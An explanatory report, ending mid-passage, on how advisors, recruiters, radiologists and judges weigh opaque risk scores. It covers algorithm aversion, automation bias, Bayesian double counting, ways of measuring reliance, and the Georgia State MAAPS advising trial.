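# How advisors, hiring teams and other professionals respond to unexplained risk scores

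## Risk scores and the people who receive them

A risk score is a number, band or colour that a statistical model assigns to a person to predict an outcome, such as dropping out of college, quitting a job or coming to harm. Colleges use risk scores to choose which students an advisor should call. Employers use them to sort applicants, and courts and welfare agencies use them to help decide bail and child protection cases. In most of these settings the score goes to a professional, who makes the decision and is accountable for it. Often that professional sees the score without its inputs or the reasons for it. Such a score is called *unexplained* or *opaque*.

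In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas did better than human judges. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review, published in 2000, of 136 studies in which formulas outperformed human judges by 10% on average. Professionals who set aside a good score will therefore tend to be less accurate, unless they have information that the model lacks.

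Surveys give only a rough idea of how common risk scores are, because they count AI or analytics in general. EDUCAUSE (2024), an association for technology in higher education, found that 22% of respondents said their institution used AI tools to analyse student success. Many risk scores, however, come from ordinary statistics. *The Evolving State of Predictive Analytics* (Tugend, 2020), which used a wider definition, reports that 63% of respondents used predictive analytics to improve retention and graduation, but only 20% used it across the whole institution. The Chronicle of Higher Education commissioned that survey with support from Jenzabar, which sells such tools. In hiring, SHRM (2026), the American association of human resources professionals, found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, but this includes writing job adverts and scheduling interviews as well as screening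 résumés.

### From past records to a colour on a screen

Take two invented people. Nadia is a second-year biology student at a large university. Tom has applied for a job at a call centre.

Both scores are based on records of other people. The university has several years of past students' grades, credit hours and financial aid status, and it knows which students enrolled again the following term. The call centre has the application forms and test results of the people it hired, and it knows how many months each one stayed. According to The EDU Ledger's *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble, Who Is Responsible* (July 2026), Georgia State University's scores use only academic and financial records, such as majors, grades and aid eligibility. Other colleges also use attendance logs and activity on the online learning platform.

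This first step leaves out anything that nobody recorded. Nadia's file shows a poor mark in chemistry but not that her father fell ill the same month. EDUCAUSE (2025) warned that models that overlook students' emotional and social lives can misdescribe what students need. If Nadia has told her advisor about her father, the advisor has *private information*, meaning knowledge about the person that the model lacks. Tom's case has a further gap, because the call centre never learned how long the applicants it rejected would have stayed. Its records therefore describe only the kind of person it used to hire.

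Next, someone has to choose the outcome the model will predict, usually something the institution already records. For Nadia it is enrolment next term. Her advisor cares about that, but also about whether she is learning, whether biology suits her and how much debt she is taking on. Enrolment data count a student who transfers to a better course elsewhere as a loss and one who stays on miserably as a success. For Tom the outcome is months in the job, which leaves out how well he would do it. Sometimes the recorded outcome is itself an earlier human decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a selective American university whose model learned from past admissions data to predict each applicant's chance of admission. A high score meant that an applicant resembled people the university had admitted before, and did not directly measure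 how the applicant would do as a student.

During training, the software then searches for the combination of inputs that best matches the known outcomes in the records. For Nadia, the model might return a probability of 0.31 that she will not enrol next term. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies that later occur, about 31 in every 100 students with that probability will leave. An advisor cannot tell from the probability alone why a student might leave. A student with failing grades and a student whose aid is about to run out may both receive 0.31, though they need quite different help.

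Nadia's score of 0.31 also depends on which model produced it. Lee and colleagues trained two models using the same method and the same kinds of input, but slightly different years of data. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they placed more than 70% of applicants in different deciles. An officer who sees only one score cannot tell that an equally good model would have produced a different one.

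The last step turns the probability into a form a busy person can read quickly. The recruiter, for example, sees Tom's 0.58 probability of staying a year as a 4 out of 10. To make deciles, the software sorts everyone by probability and divides the list into ten equal groups; a college may then colour the riskiest group red. Suppose the red group starts at 0.30. Nadia and a classmate at 0.80 are both red, while a classmate at 0.29 is yellow. A decile also gives only a person's rank relative to others. If 1,000 of 10,000 students leave each year, and 350 of those leavers are among the 1,000 students in the red group, then 650 of the red students will come back. An advisor who takes red to mean "about to leave" will be wrong about most of them, even though red students leave at three and a half times the average rate.

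### Why the reasons are missing

Nadia's advisor may be unable to see behind the red flag for any of several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

One reason a score may come without an explanation is that the model can combine hundreds of inputs in ways that even its builders cannot summarize in a sentence. Publishing the whole formula would not help the advisor much, so someone would have to compute a simplified explanation (a later section describes the methods).

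Trade secrecy is another reason that scores go unexplained, and the remedy for it is a contract or a law that requires disclosure. A vendor may hide how its score works to protect its intellectual property or to stop people from gaming the system, the two motives for deliberate concealment given in SCL's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity*. Tugend found that colleges that buy their scores may not even know which inputs are used. Purdue University examined the predictive part of one such product for almost two and a half years, decided that it was getting no value from it, and began to build its own analysis.

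The third is a bare display, which leaves out the reasons for a score even though they exist and the institution may have them. John Smail, associate provost at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, told Tugend that the red, yellow and green alerts "weren't terribly helpful", but that the more detailed data in the same tool was. Redesigning the screen would solve this problem without changing the model.

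*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) is the best-known classification of the reasons algorithms are opaque. The three reasons it gives are secrecy, the complexity of machine learning, and technical illiteracy, where the workings are visible but the reader lacks the training to follow them. Technical illiteracy matters for advisors and recruiters too, who may learn no more from a page of coefficients than from a coloured dot.

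### What a score does in a decision

Institutions also differ in how they use the score. The university that Lee and colleagues studied used it only to inform decisions. Admissions officers saw the decile beside the rest of the application, and the university did not automatically admit or eliminate anyone based on it.

A score can instead rank people, and so determine who gets attention. Employers commonly use software this way. In a 2021 survey of American, British and German executives whose companies had recruitment software, over 90% said it ranked candidates or screened some out, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt note in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). If Tom ranks 300th out of 500 and his recruiter reads only the top 50 files, he is in effect rejected without any person having judged him.

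A risk score can also set a default, an outcome that takes effect unless the professional overrides it. Under a Kentucky reform, a defendant's risk score determined a recommended bail decision. Judges could depart from the recommendation, but it gave them a starting point that a score alone would not.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's attitude towards a score, and researchers usually measure it by asking. *Reliance* is how far the score changes what the person decides, so researchers have to measure it from behaviour. The two can differ, since an advisor may say in a survey that the flags are unreliable and still work down the red list every Monday. Agreeing with a flag doesn't show reliance either, because the advisor might have called Nadia anyway.

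*Over-reliance* means following a wrong score when one's own judgment or a check would have been right. Tom's recruiter over-relies if she rejects him for his 4 even though she has his excellent references in front of her and they are accurate. *Under-reliance* means setting a score aside when following it would have led to a better decision, as when the advisor ignores Nadia's flag because she seemed cheerful in the corridor, and a call would have kept her enrolled. An *override* is any decision that goes against the recommendation based on the score, whether the decision is good or bad.

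A single case rarely shows whether people follow risk scores too much or too little. The model gave Nadia a 31% chance of leaving, and if she stays, that doesn't make the score wrong. Researchers need to study many decisions, or run an experiment in which they know the right answer.

### Three early findings

Early experiments seemed to disagree about whether people rely on algorithms too much or too little. Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term *algorithm aversion* for avoiding an algorithm that forecasts better than the human alternative. The term now covers giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, often after seeing it err. In the researchers' first study, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, using data such as test scores and work experience. They told participants only that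 the model was sophisticated and that thoughtful analysts had built it from the same kind of data. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts next to the true results in 15 practice cases. Others practiced with only their own forecasts and the results, with both sets of forecasts and the results, or not at all. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus for ten new cases would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

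The model clearly forecast better than the participants did. Across the studies that used this task, the model's forecasts correlated with the students' actual results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.49 among people who had seen only the model perform and 3.04 among those who had had no practice. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably reduce participants' confidence in themselves. Part of the reason may be that people expected too much of the model. In a later study, on ranking American states by air passengers, people with no practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed about six correctly.

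In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them revise. They told half that the advice came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from other people. The first group moved 45% of the way towards the advice on average, and the second group 30%. People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues reused the air passenger task without a practice round, 66% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over their own, and 88% chose it over another participant's.

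These results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had never seen the algorithm fail, and in Dietvorst's studies, too, people who hadn't seen the model fail either preferred it or were indifferent. People rely on an algorithm less after seeing it make errors, so it matters which errors a professional sees. An advisor who calls a red-flagged student and finds her thriving sees what looks like a mistake, but a recruiter will almost never find out that a rejected applicant would have stayed for years.

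The third finding, from aviation research, is *automation bias*, which means accepting a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. In a follow-up study, adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

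Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with about 84 for students without it. Blind faith did not cause their errors, since they guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. Like advisors with 400 students, they were busy, but they had gauges that showed the right answer at a glance. An advisor has no instrument that shows whether Nadia will enrol next term.

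Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers with no professional stake in the task. Logg and colleagues, however, recruited 70 national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts in their work, and compared them with 301 members of the public on three forecasts and the weight estimate. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The two groups differed in many ways besides expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example), so the comparison cannot show that expertise itself made the professionals disregard the advice.

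## How much weight a score deserves and how reliance is measured

Whether a professional relies on a score too much or too little depends on how much weight it deserves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, determines that weight. The rule is simplest when written in odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it will not. If one in five students at a college drops out, the odds of dropping out for a student the advisor knows nothing about are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25.

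The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more common it is among students who drop out than among students who stay. Updating is then a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Leo, a classmate of Nadia's, has told his advisor that he missed a tuition payment. Suppose that 30% of students who drop out miss a payment, compared with 10% of those who stay. The likelihood ratio is 3, so Leo's odds of dropping out rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a risk of 43% (0.75 divided by 1.75). The advisor then opens his file and finds a high risk score. If 40% of students who drop out have a high score, compared with 10% of those who stay, the likelihood ratio for the score is 4. Multiplying again gives odds of 3, or a risk of 75%.

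The second multiplication is correct only if the payment and the score are independent evidence. This means that among students who will drop out, those who missed a payment are no more likely than the others to have a high score, and that the same is true among students who will stay. A model that used only grades might come close to meeting this condition. But if the model includes billing records and already weights the missed payment correctly, the payment adds no information beyond the score. The correct odds are then 0.25 × 4, or 1, and Leo's risk is 50%.

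Counting students gives the same answers. Out of 1,000 students, 200 drop out and 800 stay. If the evidence is independent, 24 of the 200 and 8 of the 800 have both a missed payment and a high score, so 75% of the students with both drop out. If the score already includes the payment, the advisor should look at everyone with a high score, a group of 80 students who drop out and 80 who stay, which gives 50%.

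An unexplained score is hard to use mainly because an advisor who cannot see the inputs cannot tell which calculation is right. If the college gives emergency grants to students whose risk is above 60%, Leo gets one under the first calculation but not the second.

The advisor may not know how accurate the score is either, but the college can report its accuracy without revealing any inputs. In the earlier example of 10,000 students, the red group contained 350 of the 1,000 who left and 650 of the 9,000 who stayed, so a red flag had a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. The college can calculate this from past records, but the advisor still wouldn't know from it whether Leo's missed payment went into his score.

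When the screen shows a well-calibrated probability, the advisor should start from it and adjust only for information she has that the model lacks. Nadia's score of 0.31 is equivalent to odds of 0.45. If her father's illness doubles the odds for a student with her record, they become 0.90, and Nadia's risk rises to 47%. Advisors act on this kind of information. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) found that advisors at Georgia State University used notes about personal circumstances and money troubles in their decisions.

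### Double counting

Treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent is called *correlation neglect*. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this mistake is bad enough that a person would do better without the score. They split the effect of showing a score into the value of its new information, assuming the person uses it perfectly, and a penalty for using it imperfectly. The score does harm when the penalty is larger than the value.

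A source that is weak by itself can still be very useful if it adds new information. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If the two use separate evidence, a flag from both means an 83.1% chance. If both reacted to the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag adds little, and a doctor who believes the 83.1% figure greatly overestimates the chance of disease.

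Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of facts behind the score that the person already knows. If a model uses ten equally informative facts and the advisor knows eight of them, the overlap is 80%. The table applies their equations to an advisor forecasting a student's grade average. Her average squared error is 0.500 without the score, and the score uses half as many facts as she does.

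| Share of the score's facts she already knows | Error if she allows for the overlap | Error if she treats the score as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 40% | 0.455 | 0.464 |
| 80% | 0.493 | 0.528 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.560 |

An advisor who allows for the overlap never does worse with the score than without it, but one who double counts does worse once the overlap passes 62.5%. More generally, double counting makes the score harmful when the score's precision is less than (2λ − 1) times the precision of what the person knew beforehand, where λ is the overlap and precision is one divided by the average squared error. This never happens when the overlap is half or less.

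A more accurate score therefore does not always make advisors more accurate. A new model may predict better because it makes better use of grades and attendance, which the advisor has already looked at. Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as models improve, as long as the models use the same records. To reduce the overlap, a college would have to give the model a new kind of data or have the advisor spend her time gathering information the model cannot use, for example by talking to the student.

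The theory treats the professional's own information as fixed. In practice, someone who expects the score to be right may read the file less carefully and so have less information to add.

### Averaging with a constant weight

Under Bayes' rule, a professional should move well away from the score when she knows something important that the model lacks, and stay close to it when she does not. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people tend instead to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight every time. The paper calls this *naïve advice weighting*.

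A recruiter who always splits the difference between her own guess and a model's prediction can rely on the model too much for one applicant and too little for another. Suppose the model predicts that Tom will stay in a call centre job for 10 months, but he has mentioned to the recruiter that he is moving to another city in four months. The best forecast is therefore 4. She guesses 5, so splitting the difference gives 7.5, which is much too close to the model's prediction. The model also predicts 10 months for the next applicant. The recruiter has no private information about him, but she likes him and guesses 14. Splitting the difference gives 12, which is too far from the model's prediction.

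A little algebra shows why no constant weight can solve this. Call the model's forecast *a*, the correct adjustment for private information *p*, and the recruiter's own error *e*. Her forecast is then *a* + *p* + *e*. If she gives the model a weight of *w*, her average comes to

*a* + (1 − *w*)(*p* + *e*)

The best forecast is *a* + *p*. A large weight *w* on the score removes most of her error but also most of her private information, while a small *w* keeps most of both. She needs a small *w* for Tom and a large one for the next applicant.

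Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in online experiments. In the first, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They behaved much as the theory of constant weighting predicts, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers disclosed which inputs the algorithm used but not how it worked. Participants became better at judging when to depart from its predictions, and their error fell by 25%. In the third, the researchers discouraged averaging and steered participants towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which cut error by 34%.

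The second experiment is encouraging for people who must work with a secret or very complex model, because a vendor could list the inputs without revealing the formula. If the screen showed "includes billing records," Leo's advisor would know not to count the missed payment again. However, the participants were forecasting sales, and an advisor's private information is often vaguer than anything in a sales forecast. She may know only that a student seemed withdrawn, and she can't tell from a list of inputs whether the score already reflects that through falling attendance.

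It may also help to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) proposed this in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* and proved in simplified models that it gives more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error. Someone who forecasts the whole outcome makes new mistakes about the part that the algorithm already handles well. The recruiter who liked the second applicant knew no fact that the model lacked, so she would have had no basis for an adjustment.

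### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own reading

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tests the same theory with professionals doing their own job. In the experiment, radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past cases. The researchers varied whether they saw an AI system's predictions, given as probabilities, and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have.

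The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

These errors have opposite effects, but they do not reliably cancel out. Suppose Leo's advisor discounts the high score by treating its likelihood ratio as 2 instead of 4, and also counts the missed payment as separate evidence. She gets odds of 0.25 × 3 × 2, or 1.5, which is a risk of 60%. That is too low if the score leaves out the payment (the correct risk is 75%) and too high if the score includes it (the correct risk is 50%).

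In a follow-up, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people give the predictions too little weight more because they are overconfident in their own information than because they distrust the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a re-analysis of the X-ray data covering all 227 radiologists in the public dataset, is consistent with this. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more with the AI's help. This is a correlation, so it does not show that correcting a radiologist's confidence would produce the same gain.

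*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which people also gave too little weight to an AI's advice when it was a qualitative recommendation with no probability. The estimates suggest they gave the recommendation more weight the more accurate they believed it to be. If the same is true of advisors, telling them how often red-flagged students leave could change how they use the flag, even if no one explains the flag itself.

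The radiology results also suggest a limit to what a list of inputs can achieve. Radiologists know that a system for reading X-rays has looked at the X-ray, yet those in the study still treated its prediction as a separate opinion. People can know that two sources overlap without correctly allowing for it. In the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, disclosure helped participants recognize the overlap but may not have been enough for them to allow for it fully.

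Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky likewise found that the best policy automates the cases where the AI is confident and leaves the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions in those cases added almost nothing. A college could follow this advice when it decides whom to call, but not afterwards, because an advisor has to talk with Nadia.

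### Agreement and switching

Comparing what professionals do with what Bayes' rule recommends requires a measure of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no standard way to measure it. The common measures can give very different results for the same advisor, as a hypothetical example shows.

Ana reads the files of 100 former students whose outcomes the college knows. She predicts whether each one left or stayed, then sees the model's prediction and may change her answer. On her own, she is right about 70 students, and the model is right about 80. Her first answers match the model's for 70 students, and both are right about 60 of those and wrong about 10. They disagree about the other 30, where the model is right about 20 and Ana about 10. After seeing the model's predictions, she changes her answer for 18 of the 30.

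The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the score. Ana's rate of 88% overstates how much she relied on the model. She would have matched it on 70 of her 100 students without seeing its predictions, so only 18 of her decisions changed.

Hospital data show the same problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists. They agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it classed as negative and 84% of those it classed as positive. Radiologists working without AI would also have found no clot in most of the negative scans, so the 97% doesn't measure the AI's influence. To find out what the AI changed, the researchers are now using its staggered rollout between 2019 and 2022.

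The *switch rate* excludes this automatic agreement by counting only cases in which the person initially disagrees with the score. It is the share of those cases in which she changes her answer to match the score. Ana's is 18 out of 30, or 60%. It does not show whether she was right to switch. It also leaves out cases in which she stops checking because the score matches her first impression.

To compute a switch rate, researchers need to record each person's judgment before showing them the score. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this. In practice, advisors usually see the flag as soon as they open the file, and asking them for a judgment first might change how they use it. Field researchers can instead show the score for some cases and withhold it for others, then compare the decisions. How strongly decisions respond to the score is sometimes called *algorithmic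 sensitivity*.

### Weight of advice

When both the score and the person's estimate are numbers, researchers can measure how far she moves. The *weight of advice* is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (score − first estimate)

If an advisor first puts a student's risk at 10%, sees a score of 30% and settles on 15%, she has moved 5 of a possible 20 points, so the weight she gave the score is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she adopted it. Logg and colleagues reported average weights of 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people.

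The measure does not work if the first estimate equals the score, because the formula then divides by zero. Very different behaviour can also produce the same average. Someone who moves 45% of the way to the score in every case has an average weight of 0.45. So does someone who adopts the score completely in 45 cases out of 100 and ignores it in the rest. If the second person adopts it exactly when she has no private information, she is following Bayes' rule, whereas the first is averaging naïvely. To tell them apart, researchers have to check whether the weight falls when the person has information that is not in the model.

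### Following the score when it is right and when it is wrong

Of Ana's 18 switches, 12 were among the 20 cases where the model was right and 6 were among the 10 where it was wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person switches when they were wrong at first and the model was right, which for Ana is 12 of 20, or 60%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person keeps their answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong, which for Ana is 4 of 10, or 40%.

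Ana therefore switched 60% of the time whether the model was right or wrong, so she showed no ability to tell its good predictions from its bad ones. Her accuracy still rose from 70% to 76% because the model was right more often than she was when they disagreed. Suppose two colleagues, Ben and Carla, start with the same answers as Ana but respond to the model differently.

| | Switches when the model is right (of 20) | Switches when the model is wrong (of 10) | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Final accuracy |
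|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 6 | 88% | 60% | 76% |
| Ben | 16 | 10 | 96% | 87% | 76% |
| Carla | 6 | 0 | 76% | 20% | 76% |

All three finish with the same accuracy, which is below the model's 80%. But they need different help. Ben gives way even when he is right, while Carla never follows a bad prediction but turns down 14 good ones. Separate rates for right and wrong predictions also help in judging a change to the screen, such as adding explanations. Khanna, Wang and colleagues found in *AI Transparency Paradox* that explanations raised medical students' diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

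In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used separate rates in an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI system. The system combined an assessment of the car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. When the assessments agreed, people who could see them followed the advice more often. Agreement was no reason to trust the system more, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions. The extra detail therefore made people more compliant without helping them spot errors. An advisor may similarly take a red flag as confirmation of something she has already read in the file.

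Researchers calculate "over-reliance" in several ways, so two experiments may report different levels of it even if people behaved identically in both. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional approach that counts every wrong final decision that matches wrong advice. By this measure Ana's over-reliance is 80%, because she ended up wrong about 16 of the 20 students the model was wrong about. But she was already wrong about 10 of those 16 before she saw any advice. Counting only the 10 students she was right about at first, she gave up a correct answer for 6, or 60%. A third formula, listed in the review's appendix, divides the same 6 cases by all 30 initial disagreements and gives 20%.

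Experiments differ in how they measure reliance. Of the 22 in the review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 some form of over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 under-reliance. The review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these 22 are the more careful studies. Twenty used lay participants such as online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured single decisions rather than changes in reliance over time. The measures have improved faster than the evidence about professionals, who may see the same kind of score every week for years.

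### Why stated trust is a poor guide

Many of these experiments also asked people about their attitudes. Five used a standard questionnaire on trust in automation, and four used another kind of trust rating. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these answers do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

People's trust in a score can differ from their reliance on it, partly because trust is a general attitude, while reliance happens case by case. Suppose a recruiter rates her trust in a score at 6 out of 7. Her decisions match it in 90 cases out of 100, but 88 would have matched without it because she looks for the same things as the model. Her colleague rates his trust at 3. His decisions would match the score in 60 cases out of 100 without it, but they match in 85 with it because he has 500 applications to review in one afternoon. The score adds 2 matches for her and 25 for him, so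 he relies on it far more even though he trusts it less.

People can also be wrong about the system they are rating, as Skitka's students were when they underestimated their flight aid. A high rating may mean only that the system tends to agree with the person, which is weak evidence of accuracy if both use the same facts. An employer needs records of its recruiters' decisions to learn whether they use the score, because a survey will show only whether they like it.

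### When the outcome is missing

Ana's rates depend on knowing what happened to all 100 students. But in hiring and in court, professionals' decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. The call centre has no results for the applicants it rejected, and a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him.

Suppose that hiring software recommends rejecting 100 applicants. The recruiter hires 20 of them anyway, and 14 of the 20 (70%) stay for at least a year. The company can't tell from this whether she chose well, because it doesn't know how many of the 80 rejected applicants would also have stayed. If 56 of them would have, that is also 70%, and she did no better than picking at random. If only 24 would have, she chose well. When she rejects someone the software recommended, the company learns nothing about whether she was right, because that person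 never works there.

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using old cases with known outcomes, as Dietvorst and colleagues did with business students, but the participants' decisions don't affect real people. In the field, researchers can sometimes use random assignment. If defendants are assigned to strict and lenient judges more or less at random, the outcomes of those released by lenient judges show what would have happened to some of the people whom strict judges detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, develops methods for judging the accuracy of bail overrides when researchers see outcomes for only some defendants.

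Colleges, by contrast, can see whether every student enrols again, but the advisor's call may have changed the result. Suppose 35 out of 100 red-flagged students would leave without help, and advisors call and persuade 10 of them to stay. Only 25 leave, so the score looks too pessimistic even though it was accurate. A new model trained on these records could then rate similar students as lower risk, and fewer of them would get a call. This also makes it hard to judge the advisors. Schechtman and colleagues could test whether advisors' choices were related to student outcomes in ways not explained by the data available to an algorithm, but passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

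## College and employment advisors

An advisor's call may itself keep a student enrolled, so the best test of an advising programme is a randomized trial, which compares students who received the advising with similar students who did not. One such trial began in 2016 at eleven large public universities in the United States. Georgia State University led it, and its advisors kept detailed records of what they did for each student.

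### The Georgia State trial

The trial tested Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), a programme for new students who came from low-income families or were the first in their families to go to college. Schechtman and colleagues count 1,037 participants at Georgia State, 520 in the treatment group and 517 in the control group. The control group had the university's standard advisors. Five specially trained advisors worked with the treatment group, three at a time.

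These advisors regularly reviewed each student's degree plan, watched for early warnings and tried to step in while a problem was still small. One of their tools was an academic risk score called the "predicted support level", which appeared in software from the vendor EAB. Advisors could see the score, but students could not.

*Four Years Later*, from the trial's evaluator, Ithaka S+R, found that after four years treated students had grade averages 0.16 points higher than the control group and had earned nearly six more credits, but were not yet significantly more likely to have graduated. The difference in graduation was significant by the sixth year, when 68% of treated students had earned a degree, compared with 61% of the control group, according to *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023). That analysis covers 964 students and excludes those who proved ineligible,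 opted out or died. The gain amounts to about 34 extra graduates among 488 treated students, though the margin of error puts it anywhere from roughly 1 to 13 percentage points.

The trial does not show that the score caused this gain. Georgia State's control students also received early outreach and advising that drew on data, only less intensively. The two groups therefore differed in who advised them and how closely, not in whether the university had predictions about them. The university's earlier successes, which the press often credited to analytics, are also hard to attribute to the predictions. Klempin, Grant and Ramos (2018) point out in *Practitioner Perspectives on the Use of Predictive Analytics in Targeted Advising* that when Georgia State launched its predictive system, it also hired 42 advisors and cut the number of students per advisor from over 700 to 300.

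Black students accounted for nearly all of the gain in the trial. Their graduation rate was 70% in the treatment group and 55% in the control group, while the rates for other students were 69% and 68%. Georgia State's alerts do not use race. Advisors had more contact with Black students, averaging 23.3 interactions over four years compared with 21.2 for other students, and Rossman and colleagues think this may partly explain the result. But a 10% difference in contact is unlikely to fully explain why the effect was 15 points for Black students and 1 point for others.

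### Why the other ten universities saw no gain

Across all eleven universities, 70% of each group graduated. Only Georgia State had a significant gain in graduation or persistence (having graduated or still being enrolled). At the University of California, Riverside, persistence was five points lower in the treatment group.

Some of this could be chance. The evaluators tested two outcomes at eleven universities and called a result significant if luck alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. Two of the 22 tests came out significant, which is about the number that chance alone would produce if the programme had done nothing anywhere. The Georgia State result is more convincing than that count suggests, because its p-value was 0.018 and the treated students had already pulled ahead in grades and credits two years earlier. Georgia State was also the only university to run the programme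 for the full six years, while the other ten stopped after three.

Rossman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how fully each university carried out the programme. MAAPS grew out of Georgia State's own advising reforms, so the university already had the central advising office and habits that the programme required. Its MAAPS students had no other advisor, whereas eight other universities added a MAAPS advisor to the departmental advisor a student already had. Departmental advisors questioned the new advisors' role, and students preferred the advisor they knew. At four universities, between a third and half of treated students had not met their MAAPS advisor in person by the end of the second year. Six sites lost advisors or other staff, which pushed caseloads well above the planned 150 students. The pandemic then disrupted the last two and a half years at every site.

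The alerts also fitted badly into advisors' daily work. A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. At others, the system did not send warnings to advisors, so they had to search the data for students in trouble, and those who didn't search often enough reached students late. Some universities had several alert systems in different offices, and advisors had to piece the information together.

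Georgia State's advisors did not contact students more often than MAAPS advisors elsewhere, so Rossman and colleagues stress the quality of the university's alerts and student support. But because only one university succeeded, nobody can tell whether the alerts, the single advisor or the extra three years mattered most. One other university made the MAAPS advisor the student's only advisor and saw no gain, but it was short of advisors and late in setting up its alerts.

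### Looking for expertise in the advisors' logs

The five advisors at Georgia State logged 5,269 meetings in the first four years. For each meeting, they recorded which of 20 kinds of action they took, such as telling a student to see an instructor or suggesting career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues searched these logs for signs that advisors were acting on private information. They adapted a test that Alur and colleagues devised for predictions in medical triage.

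The test starts by pairing students who are similar in the data a model would use. For example, two more invented students, Priya and Sam, arrive with nearly the same high school grades, test scores and family finances. One semester, an advisor works on a degree plan with Priya but not with Sam, and only Priya finishes that semester with a grade average above 3.5. The difference within one pair could easily be a coincidence, so the researchers made many pairs.

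They then had a computer toss a coin for each pair. On heads, it swapped the two students' actions but not their grades, so the records showed Sam with the degree plan and Priya without one. Next, the researchers counted the mismatches, which were students who had a plan but low grades or no plan but high grades. If the advisors' choices had no connection with grades beyond what the model's data explain, mismatches should be no less common in the real records than in the swapped ones.

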